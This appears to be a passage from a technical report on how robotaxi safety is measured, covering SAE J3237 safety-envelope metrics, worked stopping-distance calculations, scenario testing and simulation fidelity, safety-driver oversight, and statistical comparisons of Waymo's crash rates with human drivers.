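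Wishart explained the practice in October 2025 on the Center for Auto Safety podcast *AV metrics and safety with Jeff Wishart*. The first group of metrics concerns the safety envelope, a boundary in space and time that a vehicle should keep between itself and other road users. One metric, the safety envelope ratio, is the measured separation divided by the required separation.

Suppose the robotaxi should stay 20 m behind the vehicle ahead. If it closes to 12 m, the ratio of actual to required distance is 0.6 and the robotaxi has committed a violation. If a van cuts in 12 m ahead, the ratio is the same, but J3237 classes the event as an infringement because the van caused it. In both cases the robotaxi should restore the gap within a set time. A developer that counted only violations would miss a robotaxi that never restores the gap after other drivers cut in.

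J3237 also groups metrics by the data they need. An outsider can calculate a black-box metric from a camera at an intersection. Grey-box metrics need status messages from the ADS, such as whether it was driving at the time. White-box metrics need more data, such as what the perception software detected. An evaluator can therefore learn something about a car without asking its developer for all the data, which Wishart said had been a sensitive point for companies.

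The 2022 draft that Como describes shows more of the likely range of metrics. Its black-box metrics included collisions, lane stability, traffic-law violations and predictable acceleration. Its white-box metrics included recognising the edge of the ODD and obeying a person directing traffic. The list changed before publication. The draft classed the safety envelope ratio as a white-box metric, while Wishart described it in 2025 as a black-box one.

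A traffic-law violation is easy to record but can be hard to judge. If a police officer waves the robotaxi across a double line to get round a fallen tree, the metric still counts a violation, and the evaluator has to decide whether it matters. Roadside camera footage would show that the robotaxi crossed the line, but not why. That may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to investigate, but the company's engineers need the internal data to find the cause.

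The AVSC had already published its own list, which covers crashes, citable traffic violations, the safety envelope, control of the vehicle's motion, and reaction time to events, according to AVSC's *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium Publishes First Industry-Led Guidance*. AVSC (2021) designed the recommendations mainly to support a manufacturer's decision to deploy and monitor a managed Level 4 or 5 fleet. The invented company could therefore use the AVSC list to choose what to record and J3237 to define many of the measurements.

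### What J3237 leaves out

SAE's J3237 excludes fallback, cybersecurity, maintenance and interactions with passengers. Wishart said it covers nominal driving, when conditions are more or less normal, and that fallback and avoiding imminent crashes would need further metrics.

The exclusions affect a large part of the robotaxi's risk budget. J3237 applies mainly to collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and cyclists, which account for 0.38 of the 0.60 deaths allowed per 100 million miles. It is much less useful for the other 0.22, which covers faults, stops in traffic lanes, errors by support staff and unidentified hazards. Measuring following distance, for example, would not show whether a car might stop in front of a fire engine when it snows.

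SAE also leaves out instructions for applying the metrics, because different metrics suit different vehicles and situations. A developer can't conform to J3237 by calculating every metric in it and handing over the results. The safety case needs a reason for choosing each metric and an argument connecting that metric to a claim.

### From a bad number to a crash

Close following can lead to a collision, but usually does not. A metric is useful as evidence of safety only if worse values are associated with more frequent or more serious harm. J3237 includes earlier research showing a meaningful relationship between metrics and safety outcomes "where applicable", so users have to check the support for each metric separately.

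One way to study the relationship is to work backwards from crashes. Como describes research that used data recorded just before past crashes to calculate how severely each vehicle had violated its safety envelope. Such work can show that a metric detects danger before an impact, but it cannot by itself show how often the same reading occurs on trips that end safely.

Suppose the robotaxi fleet violates its safety envelope once every 100 miles, or a million times in 100 million miles. The budget for collisions with vehicles and cyclists is 0.28 deaths over that distance. If all those deaths followed an envelope violation, the fleet would stay within budget only if fewer than one violation in about 3.6 million were fatal. The company would need separate evidence of how often violations are fatal, since a count of violations doesn't provide it.

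Without the conversion, the metrics are still useful for comparisons. If a new software release doubles the number of violations on the same streets, engineers have a reason to stop the release before anyone is hurt. The comparison is weaker if the new release drives in heavier traffic, where there are more cars to follow.

### One gap, two verdicts

A simple case shows how much depends on the values users choose. A robotaxi travels at 15 m/s, 20 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s. Como's account of the SAE draft lists time to collision and the minimum safety envelope as safety envelope metrics. J3237 as issued keeps this group of metrics, though SAE's public summary does not list individual formulas. The calculations below use the formulas in Como's dissertation.

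| Metric | Calculation | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | Gap divided by closing speed | 4 s | Both cars keep their current speeds |
| Modified time to collision | As above, with acceleration included | 2.2 s if the lead car is braking at 4 m/s² | Both cars keep their current accelerations |
| Time headway | Gap divided by the follower's speed | 1.3 s | None about the lead car's speed |
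| Minimum safety envelope | Gap needed if the lead car brakes hard | 33.5 m or 17.5 m | A response time and three rates of acceleration or braking |

Time to collision is easy to understand but can miss an obvious danger. If one car followed another only 2 m behind, both at 15 m/s, they would never collide at constant speed, so the metric would show no problem. Slides from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, describe this constant-speed assumption and an alternative, constant acceleration. Yan also shows how different assumptions about behaviour lead to different results.

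The minimum safety envelope allows for sudden braking. It comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model developed by the driving-technology company Mobileye. The model supposes that the lead car brakes as hard as it can and that the follower keeps accelerating until it responds. The follower then brakes at some minimum rate. The required gap is the follower's total stopping distance minus the lead car's:

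*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂)

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the follower and the lead car, *ρ* is the follower's response time, *a* is its acceleration during that time, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are their braking rates. With a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the robotaxi travels 7.75 m and reaches 16 m/s before it starts to brake. The lead car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 6.25 m.

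If the robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 32 m to stop, so the required gap is 7.75 + 32 − 6.25 = 33.5 m. The actual gap of 20 m gives a safety envelope ratio of 0.6, a clear violation. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it needs another 16 m, the required gap falls to 17.5 m, and the ratio rises to 1.14. With the same 20 m gap, the verdict changes from unsafe to safe at a braking rate of about 6.9 m/s².

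Response time also affects the required gap. With braking at 8 m/s² but a response time of 1 s, the required gap is 27.8 m and the robotaxi fails again.

The company's track tests measured braking at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one, so it cannot defend a figure of 8 m/s². At 6 m/s² the required gap is 22.8 m, and the robotaxi is too close even on a dry road. On a wet road, the required gap is 27.3 m even if the lead car can also brake at only 4 m/s² rather than 8 m/s².

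Measurement error can also change a verdict. If a roadside camera is wrong by up to 1 m in the gap and 1 m/s in the closing speed, the time to collision could lie between 3.2 s and 5.3 s. A limit of 4 s falls within that range, so it would not reliably separate safe driving from unsafe driving. *Evaluation of Operational Safety Assessment (OSA) Metrics for Automated Vehicles* used video of real pairs of cars in Anthem, Arizona, to examine the effect of parameters and thresholds. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) lists 33 metrics.

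### Why SAE set no thresholds

SAE neither defines nor recommends values for the assumptions and thresholds in J3237. It expects them to come from field experience, regulation, industry best practice and research, and to vary with conditions within the ODD. Until then, users of the metrics must choose their own values. They could use the AVSC's method, which derives thresholds from competent human driving. J3206, an earlier report on safety principles by SAE International (2021), also sets no requirements for metrics or acceptance thresholds.

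This restraint makes technical sense, because a fixed gap that is safe on a dry street would be too short on a wet one, and a gap long enough for the worst conditions would leave a car unable to merge in city traffic. The companies on the task force might also have taken years to agree on numbers.

As a result, two companies can report violations of the same metric and mean different things. Wishart hopes J3237 will give the industry a common language and allow comparisons between manufacturers, but it can do so only if companies publish the values used to calculate their results. A company that assumed braking at 8 m/s² would report fewer violations than a competitor with more cautious assumptions, even if their vehicles drove identically. If both published the raw gaps and speeds, a reader could recalculate both fleets' results using the same assumptions.

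### Combining metrics into a score

Como and Wishart have gone further than J3237 by developing a score for a whole scenario. *A Scenario-Based Test Selection and Scoring Methodology* (O'Malley, 2023) gives the equation. The score starts at 1 and loses a fraction for each metric violation, depending on the violation's severity. The evaluator then multiplies the result by factors for the scenario's complexity, its relevance to the vehicle's ODD, and the test's fidelity to reality.

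Wishart, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment Scores*, applied the method to an automated vehicle from the developer May Mobility. They used four real situations:

- an oncoming vehicle entering its lane
- a vulnerable road user crossing its path
- a vehicle making a three-point turn in front of it
- the automated vehicle itself accelerating aggressively through an intersection

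They calculated one score from the violations alone and another with the three weighting factors. The exercise shows that outsiders can apply the method to a company's vehicle, but four situations are far too few to estimate how often the vehicle drives badly.

The weighted score also mixes the quality of the driving with the quality of the test. If complexity and relevance both equal 1, a faultless run in a simulator with a fidelity of 0.7 scores 0.7, and so does a run on a real road with a fidelity of 1 and violations totalling 0.3. The score alone doesn't show whether the company needs to improve the simulator or the vehicle's driving. The weights are reasonable for deciding how much each test counts towards an overall total, but the safety case should also report the unweighted score.

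Averages can also hide serious failures. A car that scores 1 in 99 scenarios and 0 in the hundredth because it hits a pedestrian still averages 0.99. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) avoids this within each test case by classifying the car by its worst metric. It sorts driving into five zones from Aggressive to Ultra-Conservative, and a car that is aggressive on any one metric is classed as Aggressive, whatever its other results. Collisions go into a separate category.

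The worst-metric rule can be too harsh when a metric lacks context. Como's dissertation counts braking of 0.61 g or more as a violation of predictable acceleration. That is about 6 m/s², the rate at which the robotaxi brakes for a pedestrian on a dry road. An emergency stop that saved someone's life could count against the car. Engineers need to check why the car braked and whether it could have slowed earlier.

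### Choosing scenarios

O'Malley sorts test scenarios into three levels of specificity. Functional scenarios describe a situation in words, logical scenarios give ranges of values, and concrete scenarios are ready to run. For the night-time branch, the functional scenario might be "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car at night". The logical scenario might give walking speeds from 0.5 to 2 m/s. A concrete scenario would specify a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, a wet road, a dark coat and a car travelling at 16 m/s.

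The number of concrete scenarios grows quickly with the number of variables. Six variables with ten values each produce a million combinations, and testing them all on a track at 20 a night would take 137 years. Engineers therefore run most combinations in simulation and choose a few for the track, preferably those where the simulated car came closest to failing.

Developers can also train a car to pass a known list of scenarios. O'Malley proposes one standard set, so that evaluators can compare vehicles with the same ODD, and another that is partly random, so that developers can't anticipate it. On the podcast, Wishart makes a similar case for random selection, citing the diesel emissions scandal, in which manufacturers tuned engines to a test they knew in advance.

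Scenario tests support claims about particular conditions more readily than claims about overall rates. Even if the robotaxi passes every combination of rain and clothing, the company still needs to know how often each combination occurs on its streets. A failure in one concrete scenario out of a million could be harmless, or it could happen at a corner that the fleet passes every night.

### What each kind of test can support

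O'Malley describes simulation as cheap and safe but potentially unrealistic, and closed-course testing as a compromise between safety and realism. Road testing is fully realistic, but it puts people at risk and rarely produces the dangerous situations that most need testing. Testing the claim that the robotaxi stops for pedestrians on wet roads at night can be split among the three methods as follows.

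| Method | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The car responds correctly across thousands of combinations of speed, position and timing | Whether real sensors, tyres and pedestrians behave like the simulated ones |
| Closed course | The actual car detects a dummy at 45 m and stops in 40 m | Whether it does so in cluttered streets and with people who behave unpredictably |
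| Road test with a safety driver | The car detects and yields to real pedestrians in its own district | What would have happened after the driver took over |

Closed-course testing cannot establish a low failure rate. By the statistical rule behind the earlier figure of 60,000 encounters, thirty successful stops support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in ten. The stops are much more useful for measuring the brakes and sensors and for checking the simulator. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Test Facility Safety Practices* (J3247) gives separate guidance on running the tests safely.

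O'Malley's method starts in simulation, then moves to track testing, road testing with a safety driver, and finally road testing without one. Before each move, a vehicle must cover enough of its ODD and reach a set average score. This order makes sense because it exposes the fewest people to the least mature software. However, O'Malley left a trial on a physical vehicle to future work, and a vehicle could reach the required average despite failing disastrously in one scenario.

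An outside evaluator may see very little of this evidence. *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios* (2020) assumes that developers will not want to reveal details of their sensors or test results. Black-box metrics can help because the evaluator can calculate them on a few of its own tests and compare the results with the developer's summary.

### When simulation results count

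A simulated test is evidence about the robotaxi only if the simulator matches reality in the ways that matter to the claim. Como examines fidelity in terms of errors in measured parameters, the environment, vehicle dynamics, and the appearance and behaviour of other road users. For the night-time branch, the last category would include how a dark coat appears on camera under a street lamp and whether people hesitate at the kerb.

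Even a modest error in simulated vehicle dynamics can produce a pass in a test where the real car would crash. Suppose the simulator assumes braking of 5 m/s² on a wet road where the real car achieves only 4 m/s². At 16 m/s, the simulated car stops in 33.6 m and the real one in 40 m. If a pedestrian becomes visible at 38 m, the simulated car stops with more than 4 m to spare, but the real car would hit the person at 4 m/s, about 9 mph.

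The remedy is to run the same scenarios in simulation and on the track. Como cites Fremont and colleagues, who built a digital copy of GoMentum, a test track in California, and compared simulated and physical tests. The robotaxi company could do the same with its 30 stops. It should decide beforehand how large a difference it will accept, and set aside some track results while tuning the simulator. Otherwise engineers could adjust the model until it reproduced those 30 stops without improving its predictions of new ones.

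Agreement between simulators is less convincing. Como compares baseline results from two simulators, CARLA and HVE. This comparison can expose a programming error in one of them, but both could still use the same unrealistic tyre grip.

Some teams test sensors on the track and decision-making in simulation. Como notes a weakness in one such project, by Saigol and colleagues: the simulation assumed perfect sensors, while the physical tests assumed perfect decisions. Suppose a robotaxi is expected to detect a pedestrian at 45 m but does so at 42 m on the track. It still passes, because it can stop in 40 m. In simulation, its planner takes an extra 0.2 s, which lengthens the stopping distance to 43.2 m. It passes again, because the simulator assumes detection at 45 m. With both delays, the real car would need 43.2 m to stop and have only 42 m.

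A company also needs evidence that its mix of simulated situations matches what its cars meet on the road. It could simulate the 60,000 night-time encounters it needs in far less time than the 60 years its fleet would take to meet them. But suppose one real encounter in 10,000 involves something the simulator leaves out, such as a person crouching to pick up a dropped phone, and the car always fails to detect it. The true failure rate would be at least one in 10,000, twice the limit, even though the car had no failures in simulation. Recordings from the streets where the company operates would help reveal what the simulator lacks.

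SAE's documents help with parts of this work. Engineers can calculate J3237's metrics from simulated drives, but the document doesn't cover how to apply them. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026), known as J3321, is an information report that discusses general methods for checking AI-based components during development and sets no mandatory requirements. The company therefore has to justify its own tolerance for simulator error, perhaps using the ISO standard on trusted simulation published in November 2026.

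### Road tests with a safety driver

J3018, SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), covers tests of prototype Level 3 to Level 5 systems on public roads with a trained person on board who can take over. SAE first issued it in March 2015. The December 2020 revision (SAE International, 2020) added AVSC guidance on selecting, training and overseeing test drivers, and raised the document from an information report to a recommended practice.

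Road testing with a human operator needs its own safety argument because the operator is part of what keeps the public safe. UL 4600 does not cover human supervision, so a company cannot show that its operators will react in time by conforming to the standard. The company also cannot use its safety case for driverless operation, because a prototype still being tested on the road has not yet met the claims in it. It has to write its own claims about its operators, as Aurora did.

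Better software does not necessarily make the tests safer. Suppose an early prototype makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles, its alert driver misses one error in 1,000, and one missed error in 100 causes a death. That gives one death per 100 million miles, slightly below the human benchmark of 1.2. A later version makes an error only every 10,000 miles, but the driver has grown used to watching it drive well and now misses one in 50. The rate doubles to two deaths per 100 million miles.

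The testing argument therefore needs evidence about the drivers, since the Tempe crash showed that having someone in the seat is not enough. The company could limit the length of shifts, monitor where drivers look, and measure how quickly they respond to staged errors on a closed course. Wishart mentioned estimates of up to about 45 seconds for a driver to regain awareness after an absorbing secondary task. A robotaxi at 16 m/s would travel 720 m in that time.

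J3018 does not cover remote test drivers, because SAE judged in 2020 that too little was known about the practice to offer even preliminary guidance. If the invented company moved its safety drivers from the cars to an office, it would need a new argument about network delays and what a person can see on a screen. J3018 also excludes closed-course tests, simulation for purposes other than training, and the collection and storage of performance data.

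Data from supervised driving can later support the driverless safety case, but only for the periods when the ADS was driving. A roadside camera may record an excellent stop without showing that the safety driver made it, so engineers need a status message from the ADS to tell which of them was driving.

They also have to work out what would have happened without each takeover. If a driver brakes 30 m from a pedestrian, the car might have braked a moment later or not at all. Replaying the event in simulation can suggest an answer if the company has validated the simulator for that situation. Counting every takeover as a failure would penalise cautious drivers and could discourage them from intervening, but many of the cases in which the software was about to make a mistake would be lost if takeovers that ended safely were ignored.

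## Using miles driven and crash records as evidence

Miles driven in service are the most direct evidence that the robotaxis stay at or below 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, because they include hazards nobody thought to test for. But the miles accumulate slowly, and most of them come after the company has decided to launch.

### What a record without deaths can show

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently, at a constant average rate of *λ* per mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then e^(−*λn*). A company that has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The boundary is where e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λn* = ln 20, or about 3, and the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, also used for the earlier figure of 60,000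 night-time encounters.

After a first year of 10 million miles without a death, the hypothetical company could conclude only that its rate was probably below 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 25 times the human benchmark of 1.2. At 10 million miles a year, the fleet would need 25 years (250 million miles) without a death to show that it matches the benchmark, and 50 years (500 million miles) to show that it meets the target of 0.6.

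In the debate about self-driving cars, this point goes back to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. They calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

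Even a good fleet would probably fail this test. If the robotaxis' true rate were exactly 0.6, the company would expect 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles and have only a 22 per cent chance of seeing none. One death would raise the distance needed to match the benchmark from 250 million miles to about 395 million.

### Learning from injury crashes

More common events provide enough data for a comparison much sooner. If human drivers in the district have 4 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would be expected to have 40 in a year at the same rate. If it has 12, the ratio of actual to expected crashes is 12/40, or 0.30.

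Chance affects that count, so the ratio needs an interval. For 12 observed events, the standard 95 per cent interval for the underlying average is 6.2 to 21.0. Dividing both ends by 40 gives a ratio between about 0.16 and 0.52. One year of data is therefore enough to show that the fleet has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but not quite enough to show that it has fewer than half as many.

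The result is much weaker evidence about deaths. With 1.2 deaths and 400 injury crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers have one death for every 333 injury crashes. At a ratio of 0.30, the fleet would have 120 injury crashes over the same distance. If these were as deadly as human drivers' crashes, they would cause 0.36 deaths, comfortably within the target. But if one in 100 of them killed someone, the fleet would cause 1.2 deaths, the same as human drivers.

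A difference of that size is possible because a computer driver may prevent some kinds of crash much better than others. Cars that almost never hit the vehicle ahead but sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian while driving at 40 mph would have few injury crashes, but an unusually large share of those would be fatal. The company therefore needs separate evidence about severity, such as impact speeds and serious injuries.

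### How Waymo's fleet compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and compares crash rates on surface streets only. Waymo takes its own crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal regulator NHTSA, and derives the human rates from police records and traffic data for the same areas. It counts every crash regardless of fault. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark.

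In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, an earlier Waymo study of 127 million miles, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues also matched the human benchmark to the hours when Waymo's cars drive.

The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. They then read the remaining 736 narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved driverless Waymo cars.

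Only Waymo had usable mileage figures, so Teoh and colleagues calculated a crash rate for Waymo alone. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding interstates and freeways.

| Analysis | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
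| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Any injury | 82% | 77–88% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Serious injury or death | 90% | 78–100% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable crash | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Any injury | 81% | 68–89% |

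The intervals in the first two rows come from a simple calculation on Waymo's counts that treats the human benchmark as exact. All the intervals mainly reflect chance, and none accounts for error in the benchmark. The three analyses also share many of the same miles, so their results are not independent.

The reductions vary greatly by type of crash. Waymo counted 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where it expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes where it expected 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often, but the interval for the ratio of the two crash rates was 0.35 to 1.03, which just includes 1, meaning no reduction.

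Small crash counts are most of a problem for groups that a safety case should examine separately, such as cyclists and pedestrians. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists than human drivers did, but Waymo's rate was based on three crashes, and the ratio of the two rates could have been anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later comparison reports 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where 65 were expected, and 7 with pedestrians, where 93 were expected. This is good evidence that Waymo's overall improvement does not put either group at greater risk.

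The evidence on deaths is still limited. The federal reports that Teoh and colleagues used contained no fatal crashes, but average human drivers would have been in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same 50 million miles, and would have had a one in three chance of being in none.

Waymo has since passed 250 million miles, but it gives no separate figure for fatal crashes and says it has not driven far enough for a statistical test of them. It counts them among crashes causing serious injury or worse, and its percentages imply about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected. The upper bound on its fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal and 2.9 if all three were.

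### Disputes over the human benchmark

Companies must report many minor crashes of the kind that people leave unreported. Teoh and colleagues started with 372 driverless Waymo crashes and removed those that a person would probably not have reported. Counting all 372 would have made Waymo's crash rate 83 per cent higher than human drivers', instead of 68 per cent lower.

The result therefore depends on Teoh and colleagues' judgement about which crashes to exclude, but only very poor judgement would reverse it. Human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo would match that number only if 139 of the 308 excluded crashes had been wrongly dismissed.

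Teoh and colleagues consider their method conservative because police were involved in only 68 per cent of the crashes they marked "yes" and 42 per cent of those they marked "maybe". However, police were also involved in 16 per cent of the much larger group they marked "no". These percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement across all companies, more than the 159 they counted. If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless cars, the reduction would be about 59 per cent, which is still large, although police may attend a minor crash simply because it involves a robotaxi.

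Waymo instead raises the human benchmark by almost half, based on a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, its 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, assuming that each prevented crash would have injured at least one person. Without the correction, the number of prevented crashes would be about 510. Some correction is reasonable, but Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary between places and that the uncertainty in the national estimate is hard to calculate.

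Crash rates depend heavily on where people drive. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues used a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles across an urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo used 6.71, after correcting for under-reporting and giving more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Without the under-reporting correction, Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6. Partly because of these different human rates, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues' figures give a reduction of 76 per cent. For all police-reportable crashes there, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 per cent.

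Waymo's weighting is fairer in principle, because dense streets have more crashes. Crash rates also vary by time of day. Scanlon and colleagues used traffic data from the company Inrix to estimate how far people drive at different times. Between midnight and 4 a.m. at weekends, human crash rates were 2.67 to 6.23 times the overall average. Human drivers who covered the same places at the same hours as Waymo's cars would have crashed at 1.41 to 1.71 times the average rate. Against the unadjusted average, Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes would shrink to roughly 69 to 75 per cent.

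Other differences may favour Waymo. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Severe injuries are less likely on slow roads, but nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to work out how much this affects the comparison.

The usual benchmark for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a description of how people actually drive, but warn that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo would like to compare crash rates with those of unimpaired, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

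Newer cars' safety features seem to explain only a little of Waymo's advantage in bodily-injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer of these claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars. However, liability claims depend on who was responsible, so they do not measure the same thing as counts of all crashes.

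A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside who could be injured. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in its car, have fallen by the same 82 per cent. This is a good argument that empty cars do not explain most of the reduction, but they clearly explain some of the difference in how often crashes cause injury.

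Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated that effect across all companies. Among driverless crashes that met a minimum severity, 28 per cent caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent of human-driven ones. Counting only crashes with someone in the automated car raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent and narrowed the gap by about 42 per cent.

A two-car collision is one crash but involves two vehicles. Waymo points out that American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. A fleet that counts each of its own crashed cars should compare its rate with the second figure, because comparing it with the first would make the fleet look worse than it is.

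The invented company's benchmark has the same problem. The figure of 1.2 counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If the company counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars, it should compare the total with a rate like this one. Under the rule of three, it would then need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to match human drivers, instead of 250 million.

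### Faults in the federal crash data

NHTSA's reporting rule, the Standing General Order, began in 2021 mainly as a way to find defects. It is the only national source of crash reports for driverless cars, but Teoh and colleagues found it poorly suited to measuring how safe the cars are. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for most companies. Several reports may describe one crash, sometimes with different details, and some companies blacked out entire narratives.

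In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for monthly mileage by location and a single up-to-date record for each crash. It also asked the agency to distinguish remote workers who steer a car from those who only advise it, and to code injuries as other federal crash databases do. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 raised the damage threshold for reports, which should remove many trivial incidents. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey still considered the reporting system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large-scale expansion.

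Jang also found that companies report the operator of a driverless car differently. Waymo reports "None", while Cruise, which stopped driverless service in 2023, reported a remote operator. An analyst who selects only "None" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company, and could easily mistake a study of Waymo for a study of the industry.

Tow-aways are also a misleading sign of severity. Operators often tow an automated car because a minor knock has disturbed its sensors. In Jang's full set of 2,450 incidents, the automated car alone was towed in 791, while the other vehicle was towed in 159.

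Teoh and colleagues say that reading every crash narrative by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang used a large language model to read them. The model classified injury severity accurately but identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated car had struck the other vehicle, probably because it followed the operators' descriptions. Jang therefore used the coded data on points of contact to determine which vehicle had struck the other.

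Another approach compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate, so it does not need the missing mileage. For rear-end crashes above the severity threshold, Jang estimated that the automated car struck the vehicle ahead 0.12 times for every time another vehicle struck it from behind, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. The ratio for human drivers is 1. This suggests that driverless cars are good at avoiding the vehicle in front, but it cannot show whether they crash less often overall.

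### Miles driven before a change

All these calculations treat the fleet as one system with one crash rate, but companies change the software and expand into new areas. Waymo pools the miles from successive releases because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group. The pooled figure describes the fleet's overall effect so far but may be a poor guide to the release now on the road.

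Suppose the hypothetical fleet drives 9 million miles with 1.2 injury crashes per million, then installs an update that raises the rate to 4 per million. After another million miles, it has had about 15 injury crashes in total, compared with 40 expected for human drivers, a ratio of 0.38. The yearly total looks excellent even though the current software is no better than a human driver.

Restarting the count with each update is not practical either. With a release every two weeks, each version would cover about 385,000 miles. Even if a version had no injury crashes, the upper bound on its injury crash rate would be 7.8 per million miles, almost twice the human benchmark.

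A new city changes both the driving conditions and the benchmark. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing driverless service in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. The five areas in Waymo's crash comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so the 271.3 million miles driven there provide very little evidence about driving in Denver in January.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to give old evidence partial credit, using a conservative form of Bayesian inference. In Bayesian inference, an analyst starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible failure rates, and revises those probabilities as evidence arrives. The analyst normally has to choose one exact prior, which is hard to justify. In the conservative form, the analyst states only a few beliefs, considers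 every prior consistent with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of those priors gives.

Their example is a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The claim is that it fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. They make four assumptions:

- The car itself does not change.
- For each season, the assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000.
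- The assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter.
- The car has had no failures in scenarios that represent each season's normal mix of conditions.

In one example, a vehicle completes 200 summer scenarios without failure but has no winter evidence. The most pessimistic prior assigns the initial 80 per cent confidence in the claim to a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 scenarios, and the remaining 20 per cent to a rate just above one in 1,000. The chance of 200 clean scenarios is 98 per cent at the first rate and 82 per cent at the second. Because these chances are so close, the clean record raises confidence in the claim only from 80 to about 83 per cent.

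Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a slightly higher figure, 84.4 per cent, which rises to 89.9 per cent with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that these scenarios are equivalent to about 120 new summer ones. The benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates, because that evidence cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

Their exact figures need checking before anyone uses them in a safety case. With 1,000 winter scenarios, at least one prior that meets all the stated assumptions gives a confidence of about 85 per cent, so 89.9 per cent cannot be the minimum. The discount on old evidence may therefore need to be larger than they suggest.

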